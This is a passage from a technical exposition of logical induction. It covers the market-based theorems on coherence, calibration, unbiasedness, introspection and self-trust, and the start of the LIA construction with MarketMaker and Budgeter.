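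Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this once and for all in a lemma about return on investment. Imagine an efficiently computable list of small traders, where the kth does nothing before day k. Each is certain to end up with a profit of at least ε for every share it trades, in every world consistent with Γ. The lemma states that the kth trader's total volume of trades must tend to 0 as k grows. To prove it, they build one large trader that copies all the small ones, scaling down each newcomer so that the copies whose profit is not yet safe never trade more than one share between them. A copy's profit counts as safe once two conditions hold:

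- at most a fraction ε/3 of its trading is still to come;
- its worth in every plausible world is at least 2ε/3 per share of its total volume.

The remaining trades can then lose at most ε/3 per share, which leaves a profit of ε/3. The large trader never risks more than $1, and it would exploit the market if the small traders' volumes did not shrink to zero. It must be able to compute the kth trader's total volume from the prices by day k in order to set aside the right amount.

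Because of this last requirement, the proof of persistence uses one small trader per day rather than one per sentence. A trader assigned to a single sentence might have to buy it repeatedly, which would make its volume unpredictable. The trader for day k buys every underpriced sentence among the first k on that day (apart from a fixed number at the start), then waits to sell them all.

### Linear relations between prices

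Provability induction does not apply to the separate sentences "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2", because none of these sequences consists entirely of theorems or entirely of refutable sentences. Even so, the sum of their prices on day n must approach $1 as n grows.

Suppose three sentences, each giving a different output for the same computation, cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. At first, some plausible world may make all three sentences true, and the trader would then owe $3 and be $1.80 down. Once the deductive process has established that exactly one of the sentences is true, the trader owes $1 in every plausible world and keeps 20 cents whichever output is correct. If the sum of the prices stayed too high on infinitely many days, a trader with a suitable budget could repeat this forever. *Inductive Coherence*, an earlier 2016 proposal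 by Garrabrant and three co-authors, required the prices of such triples to approach a total of $1. Logical inductors satisfy this requirement for groups of any fixed size.

The general theorem, affine coherence, covers every linear relation of this kind. Let A_n = c + a₁φ₁ + … + a_kφ_k be a combination of sentences that may change from day to day. A program must be able to write it in polynomial time, but the coefficients may be expressible features, which depend on the prices. The sum of the sizes of the coefficients must stay below some fixed bound. Write W(A_n) for the value of the combination in a world W, and P_n(A_n) for its price on day n. Then

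lim inf min W(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_∞(A_n) ≤ lim inf P_n(A_n),

where the minimum is over all worlds consistent with Γ. The same chain holds in reverse with lim sup and the maximum. So if every consistent world gives A_n a value between 2 and 3, its price on day n eventually lies between 2 and 3 as well, up to an error that tends to 0. Taking A_n = φ_n gives provability induction as a special case.

The inequality between worlds and limiting prices holds because, if the limiting price of some A_n were below its value in every consistent world, a trader could wait for the price to settle and then buy A_n every day at a profit. The inequality between limiting prices and prices on day n follows from the version of persistence for combinations of sentences. The coefficients must be bounded because the theorem only guarantees that errors tend to 0, and coefficients that grew with n could make a shrinking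 error large.

As another example, suppose the program prg returns 0 on input n whenever the program helper returns an error on n. The value of "prg(n) = 0" minus "helper(n) is an error" is then never negative in a consistent world, so on day n the price of the first sentence must be at least that of the second, again up to a vanishing amount. Or suppose that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The prices in the nth group will then add up to about $3 from day n onwards, even if new proofs move individual prices.

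### Calibration and how to fake it

Calibration means that sentences turn out to be true as often as their prices imply. To check it, we start from the prices, whereas so far we have started from a real pattern and asked whether the prices reflect it.

To state the theorem, take a sequence of sentences that a program can write in polynomial time and that Γ can decide. Let t_i be 1 if Γ proves φ_i and 0 if Γ refutes it. Choose two prices a < b, and let w_i be a gradual switch that is positive only when the price of φ_i on day i lies between a and b. Suppose that the w_i add up to infinity, so that prices in this range keep occurring. Recurring calibration is a statement about the frequency of truth among these sentences,

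F_n = (w₁t₁ + … + w_nt_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n).

F_n has a limit point between a and b, meaning a value it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If F_n converges, that value is its limit.

A forecaster can become well calibrated without forecasting well. Suppose it gives 80 percent to a hundred claims, of which only 60 turn out to be true. If it also gives 80 percent to a hundred claims that are certainly true, such as "1+1=2", then 160 of the 200 claims are true, which is exactly 80 percent, although its forecasts have become worse. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that calibration alone is "not a very strong property".

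They reply with a stronger theorem, recurring unbiasedness. Let w₁, w₂, w₃, … now be any weights between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity and that the market can generate, meaning that a program can write them in polynomial time as expressible features. We can think of them as picking out a subsequence, possibly with fractional membership. The theorem is that the bias

B_n = (w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

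has 0 as a limit point, and that if it converges, it converges to 0. Choosing weights that depend on whether the price is between a and b gives recurring calibration.

The padding trick fails this test if a polynomial-time method can pick out the padding, so the objection is answered in those cases. If the weights are 1 for the sure claims and 0 for the rest, the average price of the sure claims is 80 cents, all of them are true, and the bias is −20 cents. The weights can depend on earlier prices, so they can even pick out claims that cost 99 cents yesterday and 80 cents today. But a market may use far more than polynomial time to compute its prices, so it could still have found some truths that it doesn't use in them. No efficient test could distinguish those prices from the prices of a market that hadn't found these truths. Like all these theorems, this one also permits any amount of padding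 on finitely many days.

### Correlated clusters

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which good prices have a terrible calibration record. They arrange sentences in clusters of size 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to "the Ack(k, k)th digit of π is even", so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. A market that cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at about 50 cents. For simplicity, suppose that the first five clusters alternate between true and false.

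| Cluster | Its sentences | Last day of the cluster | True so far | Bias at a price of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1 | 100% | −50 cents |
| 2 | false | 11 | 9% | +41 cents |
| 3 | true | 111 | 91% | −41 cents |
| 4 | false | 1,111 | 9% | +41 cents |
| 5 | true | 11,111 | 91% | −41 cents |

Each completed cluster contains about nine tenths of all the sentences up to that point, so the fraction of true sentences never converges. The bias is zero on days 2, 20, 202 and 2,020, as it passes from one extreme to the other, and large at the end of each cluster. Recurring unbiasedness can therefore guarantee only that zero is a limit point of the bias.

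To prove that 0 is a limit point of the bias, suppose that from some day on the bias stayed below −2ε, so that the weighted sentences came true more often than their prices implied. For each large k, a small trader could start on day k and buy εw_n/(1 + k) shares of φ_n each day until it had traded one share in total. It might miss some profit from the days before k, but because its daily purchases shrink as k grows, it would miss at most about ε and still make at least ε. Each of these traders would make this profit on a volume of one share, which contradicts the lemma about return on investment. So the bias cannot stay below −2ε or, by the same argument, above 2ε. Since each new day changes the average by less and less, the bias cannot jump over 0 and must keep coming close to it.

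With equal weights, a market that priced all these sentences at 70 cents would also satisfy the theorem, because the frequency of truth keeps passing through 70 percent. But the theorem applies to every sequence of weights that the market can generate. If each sentence in a cluster of size s has weight 1/s, every cluster counts equally. If half of the Ackermann digits are even in the long run, the weighted frequency of truth then tends to 50 percent, and the bias of a constant 70-cent price tends to 20 cents, which contradicts the theorem.

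We could also try to correct for the correlations by testing the conditional probability of each sentence given the answers to the earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this approach because we usually want the unconditional probability of a sentence. Recovering it for the nth sentence would mean combining conditional probabilities for 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of earlier answers, and the small errors in so many terms would make the result useless.

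### When answers arrive in time

The clusters cause trouble because the deductive process settles a cluster only long after the cluster has ended. If the answers arrive sooner, the bias really does converge to 0. The theorem, called unbiasedness from feedback, uses a deferral function f, which names a later day f(n) for each day n and is computable in time polynomial in f(n). It has two further conditions:

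- f is strictly increasing, and the weights are zero except on the days f(1), f(2), f(3), …;
- a program can compute whether φ_{f(k)} is true in time at most proportional to f(k + 1).

The market thus has time to learn the answer to each weighted question before it has to price the next one.

The trader in the proof starts with $1 and stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth each time, much like a gambler who follows the Kelly strategy. On day f(k) it buys εw shares of φ_{f(k)} for every dollar that it has, where w is that day's weight, and it sells them on day f(k + 1). By then an efficient program has found the answer, so affine coherence ensures that the price is close to $1 or to zero. Each round multiplies the trader's wealth instead of adding to it. If B is the bias so far and V is the total weight so far, then

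log(wealth) ≥ εV(−B − 2ε) − C

for some constant C. Whenever the bias is below −3ε, the logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least ε²V − C. If this happens infinitely often, the wealth has no upper limit, because V grows without bound. The trader may lose nearly all of it between these peaks, but it can never lose more than its original dollar. High peaks and a bounded loss are all that exploitation requires, so the bias has to converge.

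Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a similar result for a predictor that is not a market. The predictor forecasts an infinite sequence of bits and sees each bit before forecasting the next. It can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the same oracle. Its hypotheses include every computable rule that changes the predictor's forecasts in some places and copies them elsewhere. Such a rule's cumulative logarithmic score can exceed the predictor's by at most a constant that depends on the rule's length. If the forecasts were persistently too low on some subsequence, a rule that raised them slightly there would exceed this limit.

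Kusum's predictor achieves weighted unbiasedness and calibration on every bit sequence. This suggests that late answers alone cause the poor performance on the clusters. However, the predictor needs an uncomputable oracle, whereas a logical inductor is computable.

### Unpredictable digits

The 10-cent price for late digits of π depends on their being hard to predict. The nth digit is easy to predict on day n, because a program can compute the first n digits of π in time polynomial in n. It can therefore efficiently write a sequence of theorems whose nth member is either "the nth digit is a 7" or "the nth digit is not a 7", whichever is true. By provability induction, the day-n price of "the nth digit is a 7" is then close to $1 if the digit is a 7 and close to $0 if it is not. This is why the detailed example in the 2016 paper uses the Ack(n, n)th digit, which would take far too long to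 compute by day n.

Whether a sequence looks random depends on who is looking at it. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a market, if

(w₁t₁ + … + w_nt_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n) tends to p

for all weights that add up to infinity and that the market can generate. In other words, no efficient method can pick out a subsequence that is true more or less often than the rest, even with the help of the market's prices. If the prices gave away information about the answers, the sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that market.

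If a program can write a sequence of sentences φ_n in polynomial time, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p relative to a logical inductor, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p. The proof uses the same trader as provability induction, except that it buys φ_n when the price is well below p. Its daily purchases form a sequence of weights that can be generated from the market's prices, so by the pseudorandomness assumption, a fraction of about p of its shares eventually pays out. Once the trader has bought S shares, it is worth at least εS/4 − 1 on all sufficiently late days, so it exploits the market. A matching trader sells when the price is too high. A sequence of theorems is pseudorandom with frequency 1, so provability induction is a special case.

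For the Ackermann digits of π, this gives a price of about 10 cents on day n, long before anyone could compute the digit. The theorem assumes that the digits are unpredictable and proves nothing about π itself.

The clusters do not count as pseudorandom under this definition, because their frequency of truth does not converge with equal weights. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version that tests a sequence only with patient weights, whose total between day n and day f(n) never exceeds C, for some deferral function f and constant C. If f(n) is late enough, patient weights cannot become concentrated on a single cluster while its answer is still unknown, and the frequency can converge. This version also allows the correct probability p_n to change from day to day and to depend on the prices. It implies that if no such weights can predict the parity of the Ackermann digits, the prices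 of the cluster sentences tend to 50 cents, even though the equal-weight bias keeps swinging by 40 cents or more in each direction.

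## Beliefs about its own axioms and its own beliefs

Provability induction applies to any sequence of theorems that a program can generate quickly, including theorems about proofs in the theory Γ and theorems about the market's own prices.

### How arithmetic can mention a price

Results about such sentences assume that Γ can represent computable functions. This means that for every computable function f, there is a formula such that f(n) = y exactly when Γ proves that y is the only number satisfying the formula for input n. Peano arithmetic has this property.

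A market is a program, so "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents" is a sentence of arithmetic about a program's output. As with the sentences about the slow program prg, we can write it without running the program, and Γ always proves or refutes it. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic therefore assigns prices to sentences about its own prices.

Sentences about the limiting beliefs P_∞ are harder to handle, since no program can compute those values. Garrabrant asked whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic meets a list of conditions. The first is that Peano arithmetic proves, for every φ, that P_∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1. The theorems on introspection and self-trust avoid this difficulty because they concern only prices on particular days.

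### Consistency up to a bound

Let Con(k) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from Γ has k or fewer symbols". A program can check Con(k) for any particular k by going through a finite list of strings, so if Γ is consistent, Con(k) is true and Γ proves it. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The sentences Con(f(1)), Con(f(2)), Con(f(3)), … are then all theorems, and a program can write them quickly by using the definition of f instead of its values. Provability induction therefore implies that the price of Con(f(n)) on day n tends to $1.

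The same proof works for theories other than Γ. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, are stronger than Peano arithmetic and prove it consistent. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic still assigns probability approaching 1 to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols, because checking finitely many strings requires only arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results "unimpressive" on their own, since a program could achieve both by treating every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction. Such a program would accept an inconsistent theory for a very long time. With a logical inductor, however, if a program can quickly write a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n also tends to $1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. Each of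 these sentences is a theorem, because writing out the contradiction proves it.

The result extends from searches for a contradiction in a consistent theory to other programs that never halt. For any sequence of such programs that can be generated quickly, and any computable function f, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero as n grows, even if Γ cannot prove that the programs run forever.

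### Why the general statement stays uncertain

"Peano arithmetic is consistent" is the claim that Con(k) holds for every k. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove this sentence. It also does not refute the sentence, since everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. By Garrabrant and colleagues' non-dogmatism theorem, P_∞(φ) is above 0 unless Γ refutes φ, and below 1 unless Γ proves φ. The limiting price of the sentence is therefore strictly between 0 and 1.

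To prove the first half, suppose that Γ does not refute φ but that the price of φ tends to zero. A trader buys one share for at most 50 cents once the price is low enough, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. φ is always true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the market. The proof of the second half is similar, but uses a trader that sells shares.

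In the worlds where Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the "number" that codes a proof of a contradiction is nonstandard, meaning it is larger than each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every individual Con(k) is therefore still true in such a world. The deductive process never rules these worlds out, so a logical inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, however many instances of Con(k) it accepts. Non-dogmatism also does not require the limiting price of the consistency statement to be high.

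The limiting price of "Γ is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1 only if Γ does not prove its own inconsistency, so a formal version of the result should assume this. A consistent theory can fail this condition. For example, let Γ be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Γ is consistent by Gödel's theorem, but it proves its own inconsistency, so the limiting price of "Γ is consistent" is 0. The price of Con(f(n)) on day n still tends to $1.

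Someone who accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent can still use the inductor by conditioning on that statement. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1 because the market may at first price "φ and ψ" above ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. If the price of consistency had fallen to 0, prices conditional on it might have been useless.

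### Introspection

The next question is whether the market's prices for sentences about its own current prices are accurate. Take a sequence of sentences φ_n that a program can write in polynomial time, and two sequences of probabilities a_n and b_n, which may depend on the market's prices through expressible features. Let ψ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between a_n and b_n". The introspection theorem has two error margins. For any efficiently computable positive margins δ_n that tend to 0, there are positive numbers ε_n, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

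- if P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) is at or below a_n − δ_n, or at or above b_n + δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

For example, let the interval run from 0.6 to 0.8 and let δ_n = 1/n. On day 1,000, the theorem covers prices of φ that are between 0.601 and 0.799, 0.599 or less, or 0.801 or more. It gives no guarantee within 0.001 of either endpoint. We choose δ_n, but the theorem puts no bound on how slowly ε_n shrinks.

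Polynomial-time traders can enforce this because their formulas use the price of φ_n without computing it. If φ_n costs 70 cents and ψ_n costs 50 cents, the trader buys ψ_n, which is certain to pay $1 eventually.

The proof uses a gradual switch s_n, an expressible feature that equals 1 when the price of φ_n is inside the interval by at least δ_n and equals 0 when it is outside. If s_n is above 0, ψ_n is true in every world consistent with Γ. So the combination s_n × (1 − ψ_n) is worth zero in all those worlds, and by affine coherence its price, s_n × (1 − P_n(ψ_n)), tends to zero. On days when s_n = 1, the price of ψ_n is therefore close to $1.

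### A sentence about its own price

Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard method for constructing self-referential sentences, gives a sentence χ_n for each day n such that Γ proves

χ_n is true if and only if P_n(χ_n) < 0.8.

χ_n amounts to "my price on day n is below 80 cents". In their 2017 summary, Garrabrant and colleagues relate such sentences to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a prisoner will be hanged on a day when he does not expect it. They also imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. If you become sure that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, and if you become sure that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true.

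The price of χ_n on day n tends to 80 cents, just as it tends to 50 cents when the threshold is 50 cents. Buyers would profit if the price kept returning to well below 80 cents, and sellers would profit if it kept rising well above. The formal proof again uses a gradual switch. When the price is below 80 cents, χ_n is true in every consistent world, so the price of (switch) × (1 − χ_n) must tend to zero. This is impossible if the switch keeps returning to 1 while the price of χ_n is 70 cents.

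Recurring unbiasedness implies that, from some day on, the price of χ_n is within 2⁻ⁿ dollars of 80 cents, though the proof does not establish which day. Let the weight on day n rise from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 80 cents to 2⁻ⁿ dollars below 80 cents. A program can write this weight in polynomial time. Every sentence with a positive weight is true, and the prices tend to 80 cents, so if the weights added up to infinity, the bias would tend to −20 cents. That contradicts the theorem, under which 0 must be a limit point of the bias. The weights therefore have a finite sum, and the price is 2⁻ⁿ dollars or more below 80 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument for prices above 80 cents, where the bias would tend to +80 cents, shows that the price is 2⁻ⁿ dollars or more above 80 cents on only finitely many days.

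The price cannot stay at 80 cents, because then every χ_n would be false and sentences priced at 80 cents would never come true. Consider a sequence of days spaced so far apart that a program can rerun the market for each day, and so learn whether χ_n was true, before the next day in the sequence. Unbiasedness from feedback then applies, and the fraction of true sentences on those days tends to 80 percent. The price is therefore just below 80 cents on about four of every five of those days, and at or just above 80 cents on the rest. Over all days, the theorems guarantee only that 80 percent is a limit point of this fraction.

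χ_n is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents, but no expressible feature can test for this because the answer jumps from "no" to "yes" at a single price. Traders can only use tests that change continuously with the price, and none of these can pick out days on which the probability of χ_n is persistently above or below 80 percent.

This example also shows why the introspection theorem needs the margin δ_n. The sentence "The price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents" is equivalent to χ_n, so its price is also close to 80 cents. Without the margin, the theorem would require that price to be close to $1 or $0.

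### Expected values of uncertain quantities

To state what a logical inductor expects its later prices to be, we need expected values as well as probabilities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula with one free variable for which Γ proves that exactly one value satisfies it. One example is the output of a long computation. Another is the number that equals 1 if there are infinitely many pairs of twin primes and 0 if there are not. Garrabrant and colleagues consider variables with values between 0 and 1, and define the expected value of X on day n as

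E_n(X) = (1/n) × (P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")).

For example, if the four prices on day 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected value is 2.6/4 = 0.65. The formula is a discrete version of the rule that the mean of an ordinary random variable between 0 and 1 is the area under the graph of Pr(X > x).

The more familiar method would divide the range into intervals, multiply the price of each interval by its position, and add the results. But a market whose prices do not yet reflect that X has only one value might price both "X is between 1/2 and 3/4" and "X is between 3/4 and 1" at $1. If each interval's position is its lower end, the expected value would then be 1.25, though X cannot exceed 1. An average of prices avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1.

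The expected value E_n(X) converges for each X, the expected value of a sum is asymptotically the sum of the expected values, and the expected value of [φ] approaches the price of φ, where [φ] is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The number of terms in E_n(X) grows by one each day, so expected values from different days are averages of different precision. A separate lemma in the 2016 paper shows that this makes no difference in the limit, and a machine-checked proof would need that lemma too.

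### No expected net update

If you are sure that tomorrow you will think a conjecture 90 percent likely, you should think so today. The probability axioms guarantee this for a reasoner who learns from observations, because the reasoner's current probability is already an average of the possible later ones. For logical inductors the corresponding theorem is called no expected net update. For every deferral function f and every sequence of sentences φ_n that a program can write in polynomial time,

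P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)") tends to 0.

So today's price is close to today's expectation of the price on day f(n), though the price may still change a lot. If it is equally likely to rise to 90 cents or fall to 30, it should be 60 cents now.

We can understand the theorem by imagining a contract that pays the price of φ_n on day f(n). Suppose a share of φ_n costs 60 cents today and the contract costs 70. A trader buys the share and sells the contract, which leaves it 10 cents ahead. On day f(n) it sells the share at that day's price, which is what it owes on the contract, and keeps the 10 cents.

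The formal proof first uses introspection to show that, on day f(n), the inductor's expected value for its own price that day is accurate, so the share and the contract have nearly the same value then. It then uses preemptive learning to carry this agreement back to day n, because a difference that always disappears later must already be close to zero. The proof refers to the later day by the program for f, since f(n) might be too long to write out in polynomial time.

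### The self-trust theorem

No expected net update concerns the average of the possible later prices. The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes on the supposition that its later price is high. Let p_n be a sequence of probabilities that the market can generate, and let δ_n be efficiently computable positive numbers. Let s_n be a gradual switch that equals 0 if P_{f(n)}(φ_n) is at most p_n and equals 1 if it is at least p_n + δ_n. Then

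E_n("[φ_n] × s_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("s_n"),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0 as n grows.

With p_n = 0.95, this means roughly that the inductor believes that if it assigns φ_n a probability above 95 percent on day f(n), then φ_n is at least 95 percent likely. It can believe this even while it prices φ_n at 20 cents. If it gives a 10 percent chance to the price on day f(n) being well above 95 cents, it must give at least about a 9.5 percent chance to both that happening and φ_n being true.

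The proof resembles the previous one. On day f(n) the inductor's prices reflect both its price for φ_n and the value of the switch s_n. The expected value of [φ_n] × s_n on that day is therefore close to P_{f(n)}(φ_n) × s_n. This is at least p_n × s_n, because the switch is 0 unless the price is above p_n. Preemptive learning then extends the inequality to the expected values on day n.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. It covers only sequences of sentences that a program can generate in polynomial time, and only later days given by a deferral function. The conditional reading also requires that E_n("s_n") not tend to 0. For example, if the inductor assigns probability 0.001 to a high later price and the error is still 0.01, the inequality does not constrain the conditional probability.

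The theorem also does not establish that the later prices are accurate; the results on learning and calibration address that question. It applies to the same market on a later day, not to a successor with different code or axioms. Löb's theorem makes it difficult to trust such a successor when trust has to rest on proof.

### Why the threshold must be gradual

The statement becomes false if the switch is replaced with the simpler, plain condition "the price on day f(n) is at least p_n". Let φ_n now be the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Its price on day f(n) tends to 50 cents by the argument for χ_n, and its price on day n does too by no expected net update.

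The condition "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at least 50 cents" is equivalent to "not φ_n", so its price on day n is also about 50 cents. Γ refutes the conjunction of φ_n and this condition, so by provability induction the price of the conjunction tends to zero. But self-trust with a sharp threshold would require that price to be at least about 25 cents (0.5 × 0.5).

The inductor is right not to defer to its later price here, because φ_n is certainly false if that price is 50 cents or more. The table gives the limiting values for the sharp condition and for gradual switches at two thresholds.

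| Condition on the day-f(n) price | Expected value of the condition | Expected value of φ_n together with the condition | Self-trust inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.50, sharp | 0.5 | 0 | Would need 0 ≥ 0.25, so it fails |
| Above 0.50, gradual | 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |
| Above 0.49, gradual, with δ = 0.005 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 ≥ 0.49 |

In the second row, whenever the switch is above 0, the later price is above 50 cents and φ_n is false. The inequality can then hold only if the inductor comes to expect the switch to be at or near 0. In the third row, the later price is almost certain to be near 50 cents, so the switch is fully on and gives no information about which side of 50 cents the price will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the contrast by asking a logical inductor how likely φ_n is under two conditions. The answer is near zero if the later price is exactly 50 cents, but about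 one half if the price is only extremely close to 50 cents.

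## How a logical inductor is constructed

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, so the theorems on learning, calibration and self-trust apply to at least one market. Their proof describes LIA, a program with three parts that calculates the market's prices. MarketMaker sets prices at which one given trader gains almost nothing, Budgeter limits a trader's losses, and TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into the single trader that MarketMaker uses to set prices.

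### One trader and one sentence

Suppose there is only one trader and it trades only φ. Its formula for today gives us the number of shares T(V) it would buy at any price V. We want a price at which it cannot gain, whether or not φ is true. Its gain is T(V) × (1 − V) if φ is true and −T(V) × V if φ is false. A buyer gains if φ is true unless V = 1, and a seller gains if φ is false unless V = 0. So a price works exactly when the trader makes no trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0.

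For example, suppose the trader buys 0.6 − V shares. At 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share and gains 5 cents if φ is true. At 70 cents, it sells a tenth of a share and gains 7 cents if φ is false. V = 0.6 is the only price at which it cannot gain, whether φ is true or false. A trader that buys 0.1 shares at every price forces V = 1, since it could profit at any lower price.

With several traders, we add their formulas. If we give weight ½ to the first trader above and weight ¼ to one that buys 0.2 − V shares, their combined trade is

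½(0.6 − V) + ¼(0.2 − V) = 0.35 − 0.75V,

which is zero at V = 7/15, or about 0.467. At this price the first trader's portion buys 1/15 of a share and the second's sells 1/15 of a share. In their 2016 slides, Garrabrant and colleagues describe the traders in such a market as mostly trading with each other.

This method for a single sentence is older than logical induction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), study a game in which a forecaster gives a probability for an event and a sceptic bets against it. The sceptic must announce a continuous betting rule before hearing the forecast. The forecaster picks a probability at which the rule makes no bet, or 1 if the rule always buys, or 0 if it always sells. The sceptic's capital then never grows, whatever happens. A survey by Perdomo and Recht, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), describes finding the probability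 by checking 1 and 0 first and, if neither works, repeatedly halving the interval between them. Ten halvings locate it to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Several sentences at once

Halving an interval is not enough when there are several sentences, because changing one price can change the trades in all the others. Let x and y be the prices of φ and "not φ", and suppose a trader buys 1 − x − y shares of each. Any two prices that add up to $1 will stop it from trading. If we add a trader that buys 0.6 − x shares of φ, only x = 0.6 and y = 0.4 will stop both from trading. The first trader makes the two prices consistent without making a prediction about φ. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this an important difference from standard methods of combining experts, in which every expert has to make its own predictions.

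If the trader trades k sentences, a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a price-adjustment map on this cube:

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)(φ))).

Here V is the whole list of prices, and T(V)(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader buys at those prices. The map raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1.

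The map adds a number of shares to a price, which the paper acknowledges is odd. IssaRice's notes on the proof, *Logical inductor construction*, explain how one might arrive at it. A rule that moved each price up or down by a small fixed amount would be discontinuous and could move a price back and forth forever. So we make the size of the move depend on the size of the trade, which shrinks to zero as the price approaches a level where the trader would neither buy nor sell.

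Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The price-adjustment map is continuous because the trader's formulas are. Let V now be a fixed point. If the trader buys φ at these prices, adding a positive number to V(φ) has not changed it, which is possible only if V(φ) is already 1. If the trader sells φ, V(φ) must be 0 for the same reason. In any world W, therefore,

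(W(φ) − V(φ)) × T(V)(φ) ≤ 0 for every sentence φ.

The trader pays V(φ) for each share, so the sum of these products is the value of its whole trade in W. The trader gains nothing in any world.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and applying the map repeatedly may not reach one. Suppose a trader buys 3 × (0.6 − V) shares of a single sentence. The fixed point is still 0.6, but if we start at 0.5, the map takes us to 0.8, then 0.2, and then alternates between 1 and 0.

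Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues had already proved a more general result in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, using a fixed-point theorem that also covers infinitely many dimensions. If the possible outcomes in their game are all the lists of k zeros and ones, their result is that the trader gains nothing in any world. But in their game the outcome becomes known at the end of each round, whereas a trader in a logical market may wait forever to learn whether a sentence is true. The rest of the construction has to deal with this difference.

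### The search for rational prices

A market's prices have to be rational, but the fixed point may not be. For example, if a trader buys ½ − V² shares of φ, where V is the price of φ, the only fixed point is the square root of ½. MarketMaker therefore searches on day n for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

Such prices always exist. There are infinitely many worlds, but only the truth values of the k traded sentences affect the trade's value, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases to consider. In each case the trade's value is a continuous function of the prices, so the maximum over all cases is continuous too. This maximum is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ in some small region around that point, and every such region contains rational points.

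MarketMaker can therefore search by brute force. It goes through all lists of rational prices in a fixed order, works out the trade at each, checks the 2ᵏ cases, and stops at the first list that passes. It doesn't have to calculate the exact fixed point. In the example with the square root of ½, a price of 0.7 fails on day 10, but 0.707 passes.

The allowance is large at first and shrinks each day. For the mixture that clears at 0.467, any price between about 0.10 and 0.86 passes on day 2, but by day 10 the price has to be between about 0.464 and 0.469. Over all days the trader can gain at most $1, the sum of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …. The trader's worth therefore has an upper limit in every world, so it doesn't exploit the market.

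MarketMaker sets the price of every sentence outside the trade to zero. It does not use the deductive process, because it limits the market's losses in all worlds, including worlds where φ and "not φ" are both true.

### Keeping a trader within its budget

We can't defeat many traders just by adding up their trades and giving the total to MarketMaker. If one trader makes a dollar every day and another loses a dollar every day, their total gains nothing, and MarketMaker doesn't need to change the prices. But the first trader still exploits the market, so we need to limit how much the second can lose.

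Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a positive whole number. On day n it first looks at the trader's record. If the trader's worth was −b or lower on any earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day, Budgeter replaces today's trade with no trade. Otherwise it multiplies the whole trade by the smallest value of

1 / max(1, −W(T_n) / (b + W(H)))

over all worlds W that are plausible today, where T_n is today's trade and H is what the trader holds from earlier days. In a given world, b + W(H) is the money the trader still has, and −W(T_n) is what it would lose today. If it can afford the loss in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and its trade goes through unchanged.

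IssaRice illustrates the other case with two advisers. You have $10 and are about to make a deal. Alice expects it to lose $30, Bob expects it to lose $50, and one of them is right. To be safe, you have to shrink the deal to a fifth of its size, so that you lose $6 if Alice is right and $10 if Bob is.

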